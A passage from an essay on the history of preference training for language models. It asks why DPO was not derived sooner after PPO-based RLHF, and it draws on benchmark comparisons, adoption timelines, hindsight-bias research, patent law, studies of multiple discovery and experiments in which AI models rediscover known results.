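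Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with an average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
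| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

PPO loses to both simpler reinforcement learning methods everywhere, but I would not take its scores for dialogue as typical.

The Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, against 104.4 for DPO, which suggests its training had gone wrong. Xu and colleagues searched more thoroughly for good settings and got PPO to beat DPO that same year. The result about clipping is more convincing because it compares PPO with a reduced version of itself under the same settings.

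The simpler algorithm also resembles DPO in a way that PPO does not. With two answers per prompt, the RLOO update becomes

½ · ( R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂) ) · [ ∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x) ]

The term in square brackets is the same as in DPO's gradient, and any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels. A team that had simplified PPO in 2020 would have worked with this formula every day. It would not have had DPO, because it would still have needed a reward model and fresh answers, but DPO looks like a shorter step from this formula than from a critic that scores partial answers.

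For years, nobody published a test of whether parts of the PPO system could be removed. Researchers may have been copying earlier work, or they may have reasonably chosen to save the effort. Companies with a working PPO system had little to gain from simplifying it, and newcomers were busy trying to make the published recipe work. OpenAI or Anthropic may also have run the test and kept the result private.

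### How quickly developers switched

Once DPO was public, developers with PPO systems could show how attached they were to them.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | March 2022 | PPO |
| StableVicuna | Carper AI, Stability AI | April 2023 | PPO |
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta | July 2023 | rejection sampling, then PPO |
| Zephyr-β | Hugging Face | October 2023 | DPO |
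| Tülu 2 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2023 | DPO |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mistral | December 2023 | DPO |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Meta | April 2024 | rejection sampling, PPO and DPO |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Meta | July 2024 | rejection sampling, then DPO |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | late 2025 | DPO, then reinforcement learning |

In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, and the developer fine-tunes it on the one that the reward model scores highest.

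Hugging Face maintained TRL, which had been a PPO library, but it trained the first popular DPO model, Zephyr, five months after the DPO paper. Lewis Tunstall, who led the Zephyr work, is also listed as an author in the citation for *TRL* (von Werra, Belkada and colleagues, 2020). Stability AI, which had absorbed Carper, went from StableVicuna to a DPO model, StableLM Zephyr, within the same year.

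Meta took longer to adopt DPO, but it had more to give up. It had a working PPO system, and its Llama 2 paper had called reinforcement learning highly effective. A year later, its researchers reported that they had also tried PPO for Llama 3.1, but that DPO took less computing power and performed better, especially at following instructions. This is consistent with Meta keeping PPO only until it found a better method.

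The available evidence doesn't cover the companies that invested most in PPO. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training recipes in enough detail, and Castricato said in February 2024 that he didn't know whether OpenAI still used PPO. If bias toward PPO was strongest at these companies, it would not show up in published models.

More recent recipes use DPO as one stage among several. In *Research in the Wild* (2026), Geng and Lambert describe what it took to make DPO work for Olmo 3, and some of the difficulties resemble the old complaints about PPO. Their model would identify itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen after being trained on those models' answers. A fine-tuned model that scored worse than another before DPO could score much better than it afterward. Practitioners have thus built up know-how specific to DPO, which could one day make it hard to switch to another method.

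The *TRL* library began with PPO, but its 2026 PyPI description instead highlights supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like RLOO, scores each answer against others to the same prompt and has no critic. Developers who went back to reinforcement learning often left out PPO's critic, which Ahmadian and colleagues had found unnecessary.

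### Switching to a method and searching for one

Quick switching is good evidence that companies were not strongly attached to PPO, but adopting a published method is easier than looking for an unknown one. In the invented example, the simpler method paid for itself after five models. If the laboratory thinks its search has only a one in ten chance of succeeding, the search is worth $300,000 only if it expects to train fifty models. After the DPO paper, other laboratories no longer faced that uncertainty. A company that switched readily in 2024 could therefore still have had good reason not to search in 2021, particularly if the alternatives it had tried did worse, as Schulman said of his team.

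Outsiders had little investment in PPO to protect, and its difficulty gave them a reason to replace it, as it did for the Stanford group. Rafailov and colleagues criticize earlier work for forcing preference learning into a standard form "in order to use off-the-shelf RL algorithms". The Stanford group also benefited from other people's investment in PPO. Their summarization experiment started from a model that Carper had fine-tuned with trlX, and one of the PPO versions they compared with DPO also came from trlX.

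The timing doesn't support this explanation either. Investment in PPO grew between 2019 and 2023, so it should have increasingly discouraged the companies that had the problem first from searching for an alternative. But it helps explain why a university group with no PPO system of its own derived the loss.

Of the three explanations, a sensible saving fits OpenAI best, and imitation fits the developers who copied it. There is little evidence for bias. Testing a new method on large models is expensive, so a laboratory's budget can explain why it never set up a project to replace PPO. The budget can't explain why none of its researchers tried to derive DPO, since the derivation takes an afternoon and no GPUs.

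## Why an idea looks obvious once it is known

Someone who already knows the result can derive DPO in an afternoon. People who call the derivation obvious have usually read it first, so they know that it's quick to check, which doesn't mean it was easy to find or that anyone was likely to find it soon.

Suppose a researcher could sensibly have made any of five moves at each of the four steps. A reader can check the right sequence by reading four lines, but someone looking for it by trial and error might have to work through 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 sequences, most of which produce nothing useful. How soon somebody finds it also depends on how many people search.

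The derivation of DPO is quick to check, but it is harder to judge whether it was easy to find, because everyone who considers the question already knows the derivation.

### What knowing the answer does to judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

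In the first, students read 150-word passages about real but obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended, and each group got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated, from the passage, how probable each of the four endings had been. These are the average estimates for the war, in percent:

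| Ending | Students not told the ending | Students told that this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. Knowing the ending raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds. It also changed which facts students considered important. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

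In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, students who knew an ending guessed how students who didn't know it had answered, and their guesses for that ending were 8.7 points too high. People make a similar guess when they ask why OpenAI's researchers missed DPO.

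Hindsight changes which details seem important, and this effect probably matters most for DPO. A reader who has seen the derivation notices β log Z(x) because it will cancel. In 2020 the term was one detail in a project that also involved careless labelers, unreliable reward models and PPO's many settings. Fischhoff compares reasoning back from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost.

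Attempts to replicate the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts. A 2021 study with 890 participants repeated the second experiment and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but studies from 2024 and 2025 found no effect. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an effect on average, so the bias is probably real.

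Doubling the odds would not by itself make an unlikely discovery look obvious. If a well-informed researcher in 2020 saw a 10% chance that somebody would soon replace PPO with a one-line loss, doubling the odds would raise that to only 18%. But even the students in Fischhoff's study who didn't know the outcome had a list of four possibilities that included it, whereas no RLHF researcher in 2020 had a list with DPO on it. Someone looking back knows the idea and also overestimates how likely it was, and Fischhoff measured only the overestimate.

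### How patent law judges a missed idea

American law denies a patent to an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, but patent examiners and judges have to decide this after reading how the invention works.

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told judges to establish what people already knew, how the invention differed from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. It added that they may consider whether the invention sold well, whether it met a long-felt need, and whether others had tried and failed. The second kind of evidence is about what people did, so hindsight distorts it less than it distorts a judgment about what they could have worked out.

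DPO looks obvious on the first set of questions. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper had all the parts, DPO differs by one rearranged equation and a substitution, and anyone who works on RLHF can do the math. But what researchers did suggests that it wasn't obvious. Schulman's team had tried simpler alternatives to reinforcement learning by 2022 and found them worse, and the groups that published replacements for the usual RLHF procedure in early 2023 arrived at other losses. Courts also give some weight to praise from experts, and in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, Andrew Ng describes wanting to give the DPO team a standing ovation.

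The 1966 opinion also limits what such evidence can prove. One patent before the Court covered a cap for insecticide sprayers that the industry had wanted for years. The Court still held it invalid. An earlier patent had made the solution apparent by 1953, so failures before then were irrelevant. By the same reasoning, failures to derive DPO before September 2019 don't count. After that date only a few teams had the problem, and there is little record of what they tried.

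*KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) concerned an adjustable gas pedal with an electronic sensor. The US Supreme Court warned judges about hindsight but also made obviousness easier to prove. When there is a known need and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, a combination that was "obvious to try" may be legally obvious. RLHF met the first condition by 2022, but the variety of methods from early 2023 shows that the possible solutions were neither few nor predictable. There is therefore a reasonable case that DPO was non-obvious.

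The legal test for obviousness is an imperfect guide here. It is based on a hypothetical practitioner who knows every earlier publication in the field, which no real researcher does. Patent law also excludes pure mathematics, so judges have little experience with derivations. Most importantly, the test determines whether an invention was obvious, not when it was likely to appear. An invention can be non-obvious to any one practitioner and still be almost certain to appear within a year if enough practitioners are working on the problem.

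### Whether somebody else would have found it

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions, such as calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a culture has the parts it needs. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such discoveries, 179 of which had exactly two discoverers. In 1961, Merton argued that many discoveries with a single discoverer would also have had more if the first publication had not led the others to stop.

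On Merton's view, the lack of a second derivation of DPO is weak evidence that it was hard to find, because anyone close to deriving it had no reason to continue once the DPO paper appeared on May 29, 2023. Whether DPO counts as a multiple discovery also depends on how broadly one defines it, since other researchers published related methods that spring, but none with the same loss.

In 1963, Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model of discovery in which 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. About 370 apples have one person reaching for them, about 260 have two or more, and the remaining 370 have none. If the apples represent equally easy ideas, most of the ideas found have one discoverer, and more than a third of all the ideas are not found.

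The information scientist Don Swanson described in 1986 how an idea can go unnoticed even when all its parts have been published. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and pale, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. The two sets of papers hardly cited each other, and apparently nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with the primary form of the condition, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

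DPO has the same logical form as what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge, in which published findings together imply a conclusion that nobody has drawn. Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome through the state of the blood, much as DPO connects a policy to people's choices through the reward. But his explanation for why nobody had made the connection, that the two halves sat in separate literatures, doesn't fit DPO, because Ziegler and colleagues' paper already contained both halves.

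Other researchers have studied which combinations succeed. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers and measured how unusual the pairs of journals in each reference list were. About 9% of papers with mostly conventional pairs and a few unusual ones were among the 5% most cited, nearly twice the average rate. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual pairs to conventional ones. In 2023 Feng Shi and James Evans analyzed tens of millions of papers and patents and found that those with surprising combinations were more likely to be among the 10% most cited. Surprising combinations came most often from people publishing for an audience in a distant field.

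DPO fits this pattern moderately well. Its authors had mixed backgrounds, but citing robot control in a machine learning paper does not connect very distant fields. Both studies cover only published combinations and measure success by citations. They can't show how long a combination had been possible before anyone made it, so they are more relevant to why DPO became popular than to why it came in 2023.

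### Recognition after publication

A discovery can also seem late because people overlooked an earlier version. Qing Ke and colleagues studied such cases in 2015, using 22 million papers. To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, they take the shortfall below the line and divide it by that year's citations, if there are any, then add up the results. A paper with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40 citations in successive years scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, while one with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 scores zero. They found no clear boundary between papers with long-delayed recognition and ordinary ones.

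DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 as a way to rank chess players. Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently 23 years later. No such forerunner of the DPO loss itself is known.

DPO itself gained recognition after only about five months, partly because of new data, according to Lambert. UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences labeled by a strong model instead of by people, came out in October 2023 and helped make DPO popular. In Lambert's Stanford slides, training a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons gave small improvements in chat, safety and truthfulness, while training on UltraFeedback gave larger ones. In November, Tülu 2 showed that DPO also worked at 70 billion parameters, and the debate between supporters of DPO and PPO became serious only after that.

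The other change was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Zephyr's low rate surprised people because supervised fine-tuning of similar models often used 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 40 times higher. But Rafailov and colleagues had already published experiments that used 10⁻⁶, only twice Zephyr's rate, although with a different optimizer. Developers still needed months to settle on a low rate.

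A researcher in 2021 could have derived the loss, tried it with ordinary fine-tuning settings and noisy data, got a bad model and given up. The failed test would have gone unpublished, so nobody would now credit that researcher with the idea. There is no evidence that this happened, and a patient researcher could also have succeeded, as the Stanford group did.

### What one delay can show

DPO was found and became famous, so people ask why it took so long. They don't ask this about ideas that were found promptly, and they can't ask it about ideas that nobody has found yet.

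Suppose ideas like DPO take two years on average to appear once someone has all the parts and the problem, with the same chance of discovery in every month. Then 16% of them would take at least three years and eight months, as DPO did, by luck alone, and people could still look for a special cause in each case. To tell whether DPO's delay was unusual, one would need a list of comparable derivations with the dates when their parts became available, which nobody seems to have compiled.

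An experiment might be a better way than a list to judge how obvious DPO was in 2019. If a language model were trained only on text available in 2019, researchers could prompt it thousands of times for a simpler way to train on human comparisons and count how often it produced the DPO loss.

### Asking models to rediscover known results

Current models were trained on many descriptions of DPO, so their judgments of how obvious it was are weak evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of this problem in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival accounts was a true reinterpretation of the evidence, for three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the names were disguised.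 Similarly, in *InquiTree* (2026), all but one of the tested models did worse on scientific papers published after their training data ended.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text written before 1931, which comes closer to the ideal experiment. They propose asking such models to come up with later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines, but have not yet reported any results. Later knowledge is hard to keep out, and the model can give some details of the Second World War. It is also still weak, since it can only write computer programs that are one line long or make small changes to examples it has been given. Levine and colleagues used an online version of DPO to train it to follow instructions.

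In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters forget 20 classic algorithms. They trained the models to stop revealing information about each algorithm, then gave them programming tasks that required it. Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for the largest model.

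| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Majority vote | 0.0 | 3.1 | 87.5 |
| Strassen's matrix multiplication | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

Like DPO, the majority vote algorithm is very short. It finds the item that fills more than half of a long list while storing only one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the new candidate. A reader can understand this in a minute, but the three models failed in all 384 attempts without a hint. With a step-by-step explanation, the two models that reason before answering nearly always wrote a working program.

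The idea was clearly easy to use and hard to find, at least for these models. But they are small by 2026 standards, and the training may have made them avoid the idea as well as forget it. Zhao and colleagues think the models' success with hints makes it unlikely that the training damaged their programming ability in general.

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a task closer to deriving DPO. For each of 643 recent papers in six fields, it gave seven leading models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works the paper cites and asked for five guesses at the paper's main idea. Depending on the model and field, between 3.4% and 15.0% of guesses matched the real idea. Machine learning was the hardest field for most models, and none got above 8.2% there. When a panel of other top models judged the guesses, the best model had at least one match among its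 five for about 39% of the machine learning papers.

The 39% figure may overstate how easy these ideas were to find, because a bibliography is chosen after the authors have had the idea. A model given DPO's reference list would have Bradley and Terry, Peters and Schaal, and Ziegler together, whereas a researcher in 2021 had to pick them out of thousands of papers. Other models judged what counted as a match, and Chen and colleagues have not yet checked those judgments against human ones. Some papers may have been in the models' training data, although the models still found some matches among papers published too late to be included.

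### Proofs that mathematicians missed

Mathematics now offers better evidence about results that people could have reached but didn't. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a 60-year-old question about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured an upper limit on a score calculated from such sets, and the model proved it.

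In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. They had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and the problem may have been easier than they expected. The AI model used a formula that was well known in neighboring areas of mathematics but had never been applied to this problem. According to Physics World, this approach led to a proof less than a page long.

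Tao's description almost fits DPO too. The formula was known and the argument was short, but RLHF researchers shared a habit of starting in the wrong place. They started from the reward and looked for the policy. The delay was less than four years, much shorter than the 60 years in the case Tao described.

In July an OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about covering a network with loops. The problem had been open for half a century, and the mathematician Noga Alon, quoted in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), was surprised at how short the proof was. An Erdős problem that an AI system had solved in January turned out to be solvable with methods that Carl Pomerance had published in 2014, and Pomerance then wrote a short note showing how. Nobody had done so earlier partly because the problem's original wording was faulty.

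The largest set of such results came in October 2026, when OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Only 21% are counterexamples, which might be found by searching for one suitable object. These results show that many unsolved problems were within reach of a fairly cheap search. They don't show that the search would have taken people little effort, or that it needed only known parts. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) credits the papers with "clever new ideas".

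In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes the models as good at going through long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit" and warns that most failures go unreported. OpenAI's release is more informative than most because the number of attempts is known. The model made no reported progress on about nine in ten problems, so a problem can stay open for decades because it is hard, and an outsider often can't tell in advance whether a problem is hard or was just overlooked.

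A mathematician had also written down each of these problems as a precise question, so anyone could work on it, or paste it into a chatbot, without knowing its history. DPO solved the problem of finding a loss that fits a policy directly to human comparisons and reaches the same optimum as RLHF, but no list of open problems in 2020 included it. A good student might well have solved it in an afternoon if someone had stated it that precisely.
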